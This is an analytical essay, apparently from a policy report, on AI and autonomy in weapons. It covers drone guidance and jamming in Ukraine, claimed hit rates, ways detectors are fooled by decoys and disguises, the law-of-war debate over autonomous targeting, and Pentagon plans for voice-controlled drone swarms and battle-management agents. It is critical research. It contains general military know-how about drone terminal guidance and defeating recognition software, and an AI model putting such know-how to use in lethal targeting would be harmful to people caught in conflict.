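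The share of flags that are correct depends as much on the mix of vehicles as on the threshold. At the middle setting, 92 percent of flags would be correct if 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were targets, as they might be near an armoured column. In a town with only two targets among the 1,000, 9 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. A good result on a test range full of tanks is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would do in the town.

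Requiring a second sensor to agree with the first would leave about 18 correct flags and fewer than one false one, if the two had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated. But two drones running the same software would probably both mistake the same tractor for a tank, much as two Patriot batteries reportedly mistook the Navy jet for a missile.

### What jamming does to a drone

Ukraine's most common attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies into the target while watching live video through goggles. They depend on a radio link, which is often their weakest part. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer on an FPV team. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of the team's sorties, and Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about did so in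 about 3 percent more. Hills and buildings also block the signal as a drone descends, so pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped momentum would carry it there.

Onboard guidance takes over this last stretch. CSIS describes how it works in VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot flies to the area and searches for a target by video. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. After finding a target, the pilot locks on to it and the software flies the rest of the way. The attack continues even if the link fails, though the pilot can make small corrections while it lasts.

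Russian portable jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away can cross that zone without a link, so the jammer no longer stops it.

A person has chosen the target, which makes these drones semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. The software needs to recognise very little. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose the target when it drives into shadow. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law uses neural networks to keep tracking a vehicle as it passes through shadows or behind trees.

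Drones that fly much further also have to find their way. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), they compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images loaded before launch, so they can navigate when the enemy jams or fakes satellite signals.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

The largest claimed improvements come from people who make or use the guidance. CSIS puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent without it and 70 to 80 percent with it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent of a similar rise, from 20 to 80 percent, in preliminary results from one brigade that used the company's products. Neither is a controlled comparison of the same crews attacking similar targets with and without the guidance.

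Jajcay, who had no guidance module to sell, counted a higher hit rate without one. The team hit the intended target, with a working warhead, on 43 percent of its sorties. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. The "before" figures may therefore differ partly because the sources define an attempt differently.

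Jajcay's figures also suggest that defeating jamming alone would have raised the team's hit rate from 43 to roughly 62 percent, assuming the 31 percent of sorties lost to enemy jamming would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. To reach 80 percent, guidance would also have to correct pilots' mistakes and make up for the signal lost near the ground. That is plausible, since Jajcay writes that even experienced pilots routinely missed. But guidance can't prevent warheads from failing to explode, which happened on about 10 percent of sorties.

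The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a more open test held in 2026, in which seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres and lock on from at least 500 metres away, after which the pilot let go of the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice.

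Three attempts are too few to rank the companies, since a drone that hits only half the time would pass half the time. But if all seven drones had been that inaccurate, there would have been only about a 6 percent chance of six or more passing, so as a group they were probably better. The ministry mentions no jammers, decoys or civilian vehicles in the scenario. The test is therefore evidence that the software can steer a drone into a vehicle, but it has little bearing on whether the software could choose the right one.

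Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown very quickly. It bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of its total of nearly two million. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance spread through short-range drones in 2025 and then reached fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one such model, the Hornet, in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of the year. The number of successful strikes, unlike the hit rate, would rise as more drones carried AI guidance, even if the guidance had not improved.

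### Reported and demonstrated autonomy

In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian airfields with 117 quadcopters. The attack hit 41 aircraft, according to Science at Risk's *The FPV war* (2026), although American officials told Reuters at the time that the number was about 20. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, agents reportedly smuggled the drones into Russia on trucks, and pilots in Ukraine launched them remotely. One of the bases was 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine.

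According to Just Security, operators in the Spiderweb attack selected the final targets on their screens, while onboard software could identify and rank targets and keep a drone on course after it lost its signal. The operation showed that remotely piloted drones could destroy bombers deep inside Russia, but not that software could choose the targets, although news coverage sometimes treats it as an AI attack. It's unclear how many drones needed the software at all. A large bomber parked in the open is also about as easy to recognise as any target in war.

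Russia began using the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can supposedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. This autonomy hasn't been demonstrated, and the claim comes from Russia's enemy. Wreckage can show that a drone had a camera and a computer, but it's much harder to tell from wreckage whether the software picked the target in a particular attack or the drone flew to coordinates that someone had loaded.

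The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New York Times, Ukrainian specialists found cameras and small Nvidia computers in drones of this type but no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them. The computer was unencrypted, and the specialists said its code showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise. They believe an operator chose the gas station and the drone then looked for something like a propane tank.

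Ukrainian officials supplied most of this evidence. Reporters saw the remains of two such drones, but the article did not show the remains of the one that killed the three people. According to The Insider, that drone never reached a tank, because it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. If that is right, a navigation failure caused the deaths, and the attack provides little evidence of how well the drone could recognise a tank.

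Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports, as unconfirmed, a claim that drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defence industry figure, as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Kokhanovskyy also said the drones had no connection and sent back no video. The drones themselves would therefore have left no record of whom they attacked, and confirming the result would have required another source, such as a second drone watching from above.

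If the account is true, the drones were fully autonomous but, like Harpy, needed little intelligence, because a weapon that attacks everything it detects doesn't have to distinguish one person from another.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

In *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book about AI and military power, Paul Scharre recounts a test of a robot that was supposed to detect people. For six days, DARPA engineers trained its software while a squad of US Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, the engineers put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a distance and touch it without being detected.

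All eight Marines got past the software undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked in disguised as a fir tree. A child would have caught the pair under the box, because children know that boxes don't normally move on their own. The software had learned to recognise walking Marines, and a moving box did not look like one.

If the engineers had added somersaults and boxes to the training pictures, the Marines would presumably have tried something else, and they could invent a new trick in an afternoon. A human guard doesn't need an example of every trick, because anything odd that keeps getting closer is a reason to look again.

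Confidence scores don't reliably reveal this kind of failure. In 2021, according to Defense One, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for finding missiles. The program had learned from images taken at a slant. When engineers gave it images taken from almost overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported about 90 percent confidence. Raising the confidence threshold would have done little good, because the wrong answers also had high scores.

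Testing can even make a system more fragile. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that developers who keep adjusting a model until it does well in European field tests may fit it too closely to European conditions. It may then do worse in the tropics, even if the original training data included tropical scenes. They base this on how such models behave rather than on a field result, but it is a good reason to test a weapon in each region where a force might use it.

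Recent trials in Ukraine show smaller versions of the problem. In one trial observed by the Kyiv Independent, a cheap attack drone searched for a parked car using photographs from a reconnaissance drone. Light rain blurred its camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself, without the operators' help, and found the car. That is a better recovery than one might expect from a simple machine, but in a war the car might have moved during the delay.

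Decoys are a harder test because the enemy designs them to match the target profile. CSIS reports that AI can pick out decoys that fool people, but also that inflatable tanks and camouflage confuse recognition software. Both can be true at different times, because developers retrain their models on new battlefield footage, the enemy changes the decoys, and the developers then need new footage. Much of the adaptation comes from people on the ground rather than from the drone. Ukrainian companies favour small models partly because they can retrain them quickly.

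### Cummings's scale

In a 2014 article, "Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?", Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed sorting tasks by how easily machines can do them. Her scheme builds on work by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and has four levels: skill, rule, knowledge and expertise. Uncertainty increases with each level, and Cummings thought automation suited the lower levels best.

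The battlefield examples below apply the scale to the kinds of weapon discussed so far.

| Level | What it requires | Battlefield task | What narrow systems can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Continuous control from sensor feedback | Steer a drone into a moving truck | Do it well, often better than a pilot |
| Rule | Apply a known procedure when its conditions hold | Turn back at a boundary; flag armoured vehicles in an area | Do it well if sensors can establish the conditions |
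| Knowledge | Work out an unfamiliar situation | Explain why trucks have stopped beside a school | Supply images and alerts to a person |
| Expertise | Judge from experience when information is poor | Suspect a decoy because no gunner would put a gun there | Contribute evidence, but rarely make the judgment |

A task can move up the scale without the machine detecting the change. Flagging a T-72 tank is a rule-level task when only the enemy has them. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so in that war somebody also has to work out whose tank it is, based on where it came from and what nearby units are doing.

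Current evidence supports the lower half of the scale. Guidance modules that cost $50 to $100 now steer drones, and drones can follow rules about where to look. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn.

The upper half needs some correction. A narrow program beat an experienced pilot in DARPA's simulated dogfights, even though close air combat takes human pilots years to master and seems to belong under expertise. Narrow systems can evidently reach expertise when developers can simulate the task accurately and let the program practise it millions of times. They still have difficulty when the task changes. Lewis pointed out in 2018 that AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, would have had to start from scratch if the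 board size had changed.

General-purpose models can reason about unfamiliar problems in many fields, so knowledge-level work is no longer out of reach for all computers. But the most capable models run in data centres, and the jamming that makes onboard autonomy useful also cuts a drone off from them. The Kyiv Independent reports that the computers a 10-inch drone can carry are nowhere near sufficient for life-or-death decisions. This hardware limit may ease as chips improve.

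Some of the information needed to identify a target isn't in the picture, so better chips would not solve every problem. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's military AI at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a human but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She blamed this partly on training footage from cheap analogue cameras. Sharper cameras would help the software recognise uniforms and badges, but they would help much less with a person in ordinary clothes carrying a rifle, who might be a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep.

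## Whether lawful targeting needs general intelligence

International humanitarian law creates four tasks that a machine must perform, or that people must perform for it: telling fighters from civilians, recognising fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and calling off an attack when the facts change. For example, whether anyone may lawfully shoot a man with a rifle depends on whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep. Testers can measure how well a machine does some of this work, but the rest depends on context.

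### Telling fighters from civilians

Soldiers in a regular army wear uniforms, and the enemy may attack them at almost any time, even when they are asleep. In a war between two such armies, much of the task is therefore recognising clothing, and testers can measure how accurately a system does this. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023), a law professor's reply to opponents of these weapons, cites a Chinese program that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with about 95 percent accuracy, which is about as well as people do. But product photographs are easier to classify than a muddy jacket seen from a drone at dusk.

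Uniforms don't identify civilians who join the fighting. They lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, published a three-part test for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. Shooting at soldiers, marking targets and carrying ammunition to the front line all qualify.

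Heller correctly stresses that the test concerns what people do rather than what they feel, which weakens the common argument that a machine would have to infer people's mental states. But it can be hard to tell from a picture what someone is doing. A woman carrying a heavy crate towards the front may be bringing ammunition or potatoes, and the best clue may be where she picked it up. If doubt remains, attackers must treat her as a civilian.

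In a standard hypothetical case from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only someone running towards it and two armed people. Heller replies that telling toy guns from real ones is object recognition, and that a machine could translate what the mother shouts faster than a foreign soldier could. But Heller concedes that if the guns look real and she shouts nothing clear, a human would be better at seeing that the children are playing.

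### Surrender and wounds

Nobody may attack a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. Only a few signals are widely accepted. Soldiers put down their weapons and raise their hands or wave a white flag, aircrews waggle their wings, and ships stop firing and lower their flag. Testers can film people giving these signals and count how many a machine misses. The Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun could reportedly recognise raised arms.

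The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that the signs of surrender vary between countries and military units, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Heller answers that only outward behaviour counts in law. But the rule also protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, so context matters too. A soldier with a broken arm who crawls out of a trench without a rifle has given none of the standard signals, yet most people would recognise that the soldier is out of the fight.

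Some fighters pretend to surrender. Heller points out that this trick has worked on human soldiers for centuries, and that a machine, which has no life to lose, can wait to see whether the person reaches for a weapon. This is an advantage, although a remotely controlled robot has it too.

Wounds are harder to recognise because an unconscious person cannot signal. A thermal camera can show that a body is warm and has not moved for two minutes. That could be a sniper, a sleeping soldier or a soldier bleeding to death, and only the last is protected. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons could be used against people without significant risk to wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. Keeping civilians out of the area would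 not solve this problem, since soldiers can still be wounded or surrender there.

### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Proportionality requires an attacker to estimate the civilian harm and military advantage of a strike, and decide whether the harm would be excessive. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) divides this into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least damage, and a hard one, deciding whether to strike at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, known as "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, a strike near a school with 200 children might kill 50 of them instead of all 200 because the software recommended a different bomb.

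The legal scholar Elliot Winter has proposed making the hard problem calculable by comparing lives lost with lives saved. Suppose that striking the ammunition trucks beside the hospital would probably kill four civilians but prevent shelling that would kill 12 of the brigade's soldiers. The method might then compare 4 deaths with 12. If another convoy has already resupplied the guns, the strike might save only one soldier, and the comparison becomes 4 with 1, although the drone's camera image would be the same. A better camera would not help, because the information about the resupply is at headquarters.

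Even good estimates do not settle what counts as excessive. Heller rejects Winter's method because civilian harm and military advantage often have no common unit, as when a strike would wreck vital civilian infrastructure to destroy one tank and its crew of four. Heller adds that soldiers are no better than machines at weighing them, and that many military lawyers doubt whether anyone can truly apply the test. If so, machines are also harder to test, because where experienced commanders disagree about the right answer, testers can measure only how often a machine agrees with them.

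Some attacks, such as one on a submarine in deep water, will rarely endanger civilians, so there is little to weigh. Heller also argues that autonomous weapons will aim more precisely and so cause less incidental harm. But precise aim helps only if the target is the right one. By one estimate Heller cites, misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, so perfect aim could have prevented at most the other 30 percent.

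### Calling off an attack

The duty to call off an attack applies when the target turns out not to be military, as well as when the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. A machine may be able to count the people near a target, but some changes in a target's status are not visible. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries the soldiers and may be full of schoolchildren an hour later, but it looks the same from above.

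This is more serious for autonomous weapons because, as the *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020) explains, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Heller replies that facts can also change during a cruise missile's flight, which lasts up to 15 minutes. But the risk grows with the delay. If the chance of an important change is 2 percent per hour, it is about 0.5 percent over a 15-minute flight and about 15 percent over eight hours of circling.

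### Whether the weapon has to judge alone

In "Losing Humanity", Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they would inherently lack human qualities that help to protect civilians. One reason it gave was that judging people's intentions can require understanding their emotions, which only someone with emotions can do. The latter claim is doubtful, since people such as doctors often recognise conditions they have never experienced.

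Sharkey's argument is stronger. It was that robots lacked three things needed to tell civilians from combatants: adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" that programmers could code, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. The first two objections have weakened since 2012. Sharkey thought limited visual discrimination in narrow settings might arrive within fifty years, and cheap drones now have it. Programmers no longer need to write out a definition because software can learn from labelled pictures, though pictures alone will not distinguish fighters from farmers. As for common sense, Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond what computers can feasibly calculate. Progress in general-purpose models makes this look too pessimistic, though it does not mean such a model can run on a small drone.

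In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, Asaro also makes the legal argument that distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. He holds that the values in a proportionality decision are not fixed beforehand, because people partly set them in making the decision. On this view, better software would not help, because there is no correct answer for it to find.

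All three arguments are most persuasive if the weapon has to judge alone. Harpy has no common sense, but its users may still be able to launch it lawfully if they know that any radar it finds will be military. The treaty rules on precautions place many of their duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests that before launch a person can supply the judgement Asaro requires. The duty to cancel an attack is harder to meet this way, since it arises when a reason to cancel "becomes apparent", and after launch there may be nobody watching.

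### Arkin, Heller and the imperfect soldier

Ronald Arkin, who designed the "ethical governor" that would veto unlawful attacks, judges machines against human soldiers rather than against perfection. He is convinced that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers, at least in certain circumstances. A robot built for one bounded task could meet that standard without understanding all of war, provided it made fewer unlawful attacks at that task than the troops it replaced.

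Sharkey objects that Arkin was only suggesting that machines would one day solve distinction and proportionality, and was not researching either. Arkin's governor depends on information from other systems, and by itself could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Sharkey also dislikes calling robots "humane", because the word implies kindness and mercy that no program has. He points out that Gordon Johnson's much-quoted praise of robots applies equally to a landmine or a washing machine.

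Arkin's standard seems right, and Heller notes that even leading critics accept it. But applying it requires comparing machines with soldiers at the same task, with civilians and surrendering fighters present. The trials and combat figures from Ukraine mostly count hits on vehicles, which doesn't provide that comparison.

Heller also asks how well soldiers actually judge, arguing that critics imagine someone who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Heller retells the story of the toy guns with a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die. The boys are now 15, and there is fighting all around. This soldier is much more likely to mistake the mother's fear for anger, or to fire by reflex.

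Experimental evidence supports this. In a 1993 study that Heller describes, trained naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They neglected how common each kind of aircraft was, took too little account of how reliable their sources were, and remembered evidence better when it supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did almost no better than trainees. Heller also reviews attempts to train people out of such biases, few of which worked.

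The critics do idealise soldiers, but Heller compares real soldiers with future machines. Heller writes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than people, but accepts that common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz object that arguments for more humane machines also often rest on an idealised picture.

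Heller's comparison also leaves out alternatives such as remote control. The exhausted recruit is in danger, but an operator who fires a Ukrainian ground robot's weapon from 10 kilometres away is not, so remote control removes much of the fear while leaving the decision to a person. Heller's answer is that operators tend to trust the machine too much, as the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado did. That is a reason to doubt hurried operators, but less clearly a reason to remove operators who have time to think.

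### Judgement before launch

Heller would put the human judgement earlier, with the people who program and activate the weapon. They can check calmly that a class of targets is lawful and that the weapon can recognise it at least as well as soldiers could. Heller calls this "meaningful human certification", a term borrowed from the engineer Missy Cummings.

Heller uses two older weapons to show that attacking a general class of target is nothing new. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can search for any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine sat in deep water and fired a torpedo when it recognised the sound of a Soviet submarine.

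They also show why the approach works where it does. A submarine, unlike the bus, is always a warship, and there is little civilian traffic deep under the sea, so the commander's judgement can remain sound for a long time. On land, a village can fill with returning families in an afternoon. The commander is then predicting that the setting will stay bounded, and needs a reason to believe this for as long as the weapon is active.

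The enemy may also try to make the forecast fail, for example by putting a radar on a clinic. The commander's own side can weaken the limits too, because a weapon that worked well for an hour in a desert will look useful for six hours near a town, particularly if the war is going badly.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) expects people to become at best "programmers of the law" as weapons become faster and operate in swarms. Saxon considers this a poor substitute for reasoning about a case as it unfolds. Losing that reasoning seems to matter little for the torpedo, because there is usually little to reason about once it is in the water. For a weapon that hunts people in a city, however, almost everything that matters may happen after launch. Judging in advance can replace general intelligence in the weapon only when the facts that made the attack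 lawful are likely to remain true until the attack is over.

### Responsibility, dignity and the right reasons

Suppose engineers built a machine that performed all four tasks as well as the best soldier. Some objections would remain.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow argued that using sophisticated autonomous weapons would be unethical unless someone could be held responsible for what they did. The programmer might not have foreseen the machine's choice, the commander might not have been able to, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this the *responsibility gap*. A machine that never made mistakes would avoid it, but even a very competent one will make some.

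Heller replies that the gap already exists for human soldiers, since one who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank is not guilty of a war crime, however terrible the result. Also, not every machine error leaves a gap. If a weapon kills police officers because it confuses their uniforms with the army's, the officer who launched it may not have known about the flaw, but a programmer who did know could be criminally liable.

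Heller judges machines by whether they would cause more of these unpunishable errors than soldiers do. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 people in a campaign, 20 through crimes and 80 through honest mistakes. Machines in the same campaign wrongly kill 40, all through errors nobody foresaw. The deaths for which no one is guilty fall from 80 to 40, which Heller would count as progress. But they rise from 80 to 100 percent of all wrongful deaths, and the machines are still unacceptable on Sparrow's principle.

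It is hard to prefer 60 more deaths just so that someone can be punished, but a state that could always blame the software would have less reason to fix it. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from a committee of experts who campaign for robot arms control, insists that at least one person be responsible for each lethal decision, and acknowledges that this is a new principle rather than a deduction from existing law. The law professors Duncan Hollis and Peter Margulies, quoted in Reason's *Killer Robots*, would hold states and commanders answerable for the machines they deploy. This could work well for compensation and for ending careers, but criminal courts would find it harder to imprison an officer for an error that nobody could have predicted.

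The dignity objection concerns the person who is killed. Human Rights Watch argues that algorithms reduce people to data points and that machines kill without understanding the value of a life. The objection would apply equally to a machine that chose only lawful targets. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but still finds that such targeting fails to respect the humanity of the enemy.

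The main reply is that much of modern war fails in the same way. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't see its victims as individuals, and neither does an artillery crew that fires at a map reference. In some drone strikes, the United States has targeted groups of men because of how they behaved, without knowing who they were. Heller thinks this comparison defeats the objection. The comparison does show that critics must explain what is special about autonomous weapons, but they could answer that those drone strikes were wrong as well. Renic and Schwarz add that dehumanisation affects the users too, because routine and official approval wear down their moral restraint.

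*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) argues that even a machine that always made the correct choice could not make it for the right reasons. Many people would not want an army to include a soldier who killed only lawful targets but did so purely for pleasure. A machine lacks that soldier's cruel motive, but on this view it also lacks any good one.

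The usual answer is that a weapon such as a torpedo doesn't need to act for the right reasons, because the reasons belong to the people who use it. Purves and colleagues also allow that the objection can be outweighed, and that it might well be if autonomous weapons could be expected to cut civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000.

But the comparison with a torpedo becomes less convincing as machines become more intelligent. Sparrow accepts that the strongest form of the dignity argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. It is easy to deny that Harpy, which follows a short list of rules, kills in this sense. It would be much harder to deny it of a machine that worked out for itself that the woman with the crate was carrying ammunition, decided that her death was worth the advantage, and fired. General intelligence would answer many of the doubts about competence, but it would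 also strengthen the dignity argument by making the weapon seem more like the one that decides to kill.

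## General-purpose AI models in weapons and command

Harpy's engineers could describe a hostile radar in advance, but nobody can list every reason why a truck might stop beside a school. General-purpose models could help with this problem because their training covers almost every field. A commander could instruct one to stop the ammunition trucks before they reach the bridge and to keep clear of the wounded. Even without a rule about ambulances, the model might detect several ambulances outside a school, infer that the building had become a hospital, and propose waiting until the trucks drove on.

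General-purpose models could let soldiers give orders in ordinary language instead of learning menus. One model could also plan for many machines at once, assigning some drones to scout, some to strike and some to save their batteries.

The same generality makes a model harder to specify and test. Testers can present a model with 100 unexpected situations and count its good responses, but the next unexpected situation may be of a different kind.

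### The contest for voice-directed drones

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that would let one person command a mixed group of drones, robot boats and ground vehicles. DIU, the Pentagon unit that brings in commercial technology, says the orchestrator should turn a commander's intent, whether spoken, typed or entered by touch, into actions the machines carry out (DIU, 2026).

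Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives a sample order from the contest guidance. The vehicles must hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". An orchestrator might handle it like this:

1. It turns the speech into text, perhaps over engine noise and gunfire.
2. It separates the order into a default action (stay), a limit (save power) and a trigger (a threat crosses the line).
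3. It gives each vehicle a position and assigns a few of them to watch the line while the rest shut down what they don't need.
4. Narrow software on each vehicle does the steering.

The word "threat" in an order is difficult for a model to interpret. It covers an enemy patrol boat and usually excludes a fishing boat, but might include a fishing boat heading for a warship at full speed. The model has to choose an interpretation or request clarification. If it interprets 98 percent of orders correctly and an operator gives 50 a day, it will get about one a day wrong. It could repeat its interpretation before acting, which would let the operator catch many of these mistakes but take some of the time that voice control was supposed to save.

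Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted orders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". This list omits the reason for the order, which is central to commander's intent. An orchestrator that is given only the desired effect, such as six destroyed trucks, has no basis for deciding that the attack can be delayed.

The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work when communications are intermittent, and warns that it may eventually have to run without the cloud. The orchestrator's display must show the true state of the links, to prevent "false assumptions of control". For example, a screen might show a drone holding its position when its last message arrived four minutes ago. At 20 metres per second, the drone could be almost five kilometres from the position shown.

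A related Pentagon experiment on 8 January shows how easily such systems can be misunderstood. One "brain" drone led three others, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, the swarm was semi-autonomous.

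Elon Musk's companies entered the contest, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. People familiar with the arrangement told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not be used to operate the swarm or for targeting (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). A translation error could still add a target, for example if an officer orders a strike on "the trucks by the school" and the software passes on "the trucks and the school".

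Google withdrew on 11 February, although its proposal had succeeded. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

The contest was meant to last six months, with companies eliminated as the stages got harder. It was still running after the Pentagon announced Project Agincourt at the end of September. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test each entry live and assess whether it reduces the operator's workload, and that the Pentagon plans to publish results when the contest ends. Until then, there is no public evidence of how often any of the orchestrators misinterprets an order.

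### AI agents for battle management

The Pentagon also wants to use general-purpose models at headquarters. In a strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

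Agent Network began on 25 June, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets by themselves. The project builds on software from Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting system, and from a newer company, Lumbra.

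The two descriptions are compatible if "execution" means helping people carry out a strike. But an agent that never selects a target can still strongly influence the selection, because a commander choosing from a list of options can't choose one that the agents left out.

Agents could also catch human mistakes. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that software might check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This would help if an old military database listed a building as a barracks and the map showed a school, but not if a hospital had opened too recently to appear on the map.

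Hegseth's memo requires suppliers to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. Soldiers benefit from better models, but testing has to keep pace, and it starts over with each new model. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A computer could test a model on 3,000 written orders quickly, but trials with real drones, noise and jamming would take far longer. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

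That may be a reasonable bet for an agent that drafts supply plans, since an officer can correct a bad draft, but it is much less reasonable for software that controls weapons.

### Three places to put a model

A general-purpose model can help headquarters staff, coordinate a group of machines, or run inside a weapon. The closer to the front line it runs, the less electricity and time it has to produce an output.

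| Place | Power for computing | Acceptable delay | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff planning | A data centre | Minutes or hours | Staff plan with older information |
| Swarm coordination | Hundreds of watts or more on a vehicle or ship | Seconds | Drones need orders they can finish alone |
| The weapon | Tens of watts on a small drone | A fraction of a second for steering | Everything must already be on board |

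The largest models are best suited to staff planning. A signal relayed through a high-orbit satellite takes about half a second to travel to a data centre and back, which hardly matters if the staff has an hour to plan. Armies have been trying this for some time, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Scale AI's Defense Llama and the Chinese army's ChatBIT among the command systems that developers had demonstrated by 2024.

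Power is scarce on a small drone. Suppose a quadcopter carries a 100-watt-hour battery and flies for 20 minutes, using 300 watts. Adding a 25-watt computer would shorten the flight to about 18.5 minutes, which a force might accept. A data-centre server can use 10,000 watts, over 30 times as much as the whole drone.

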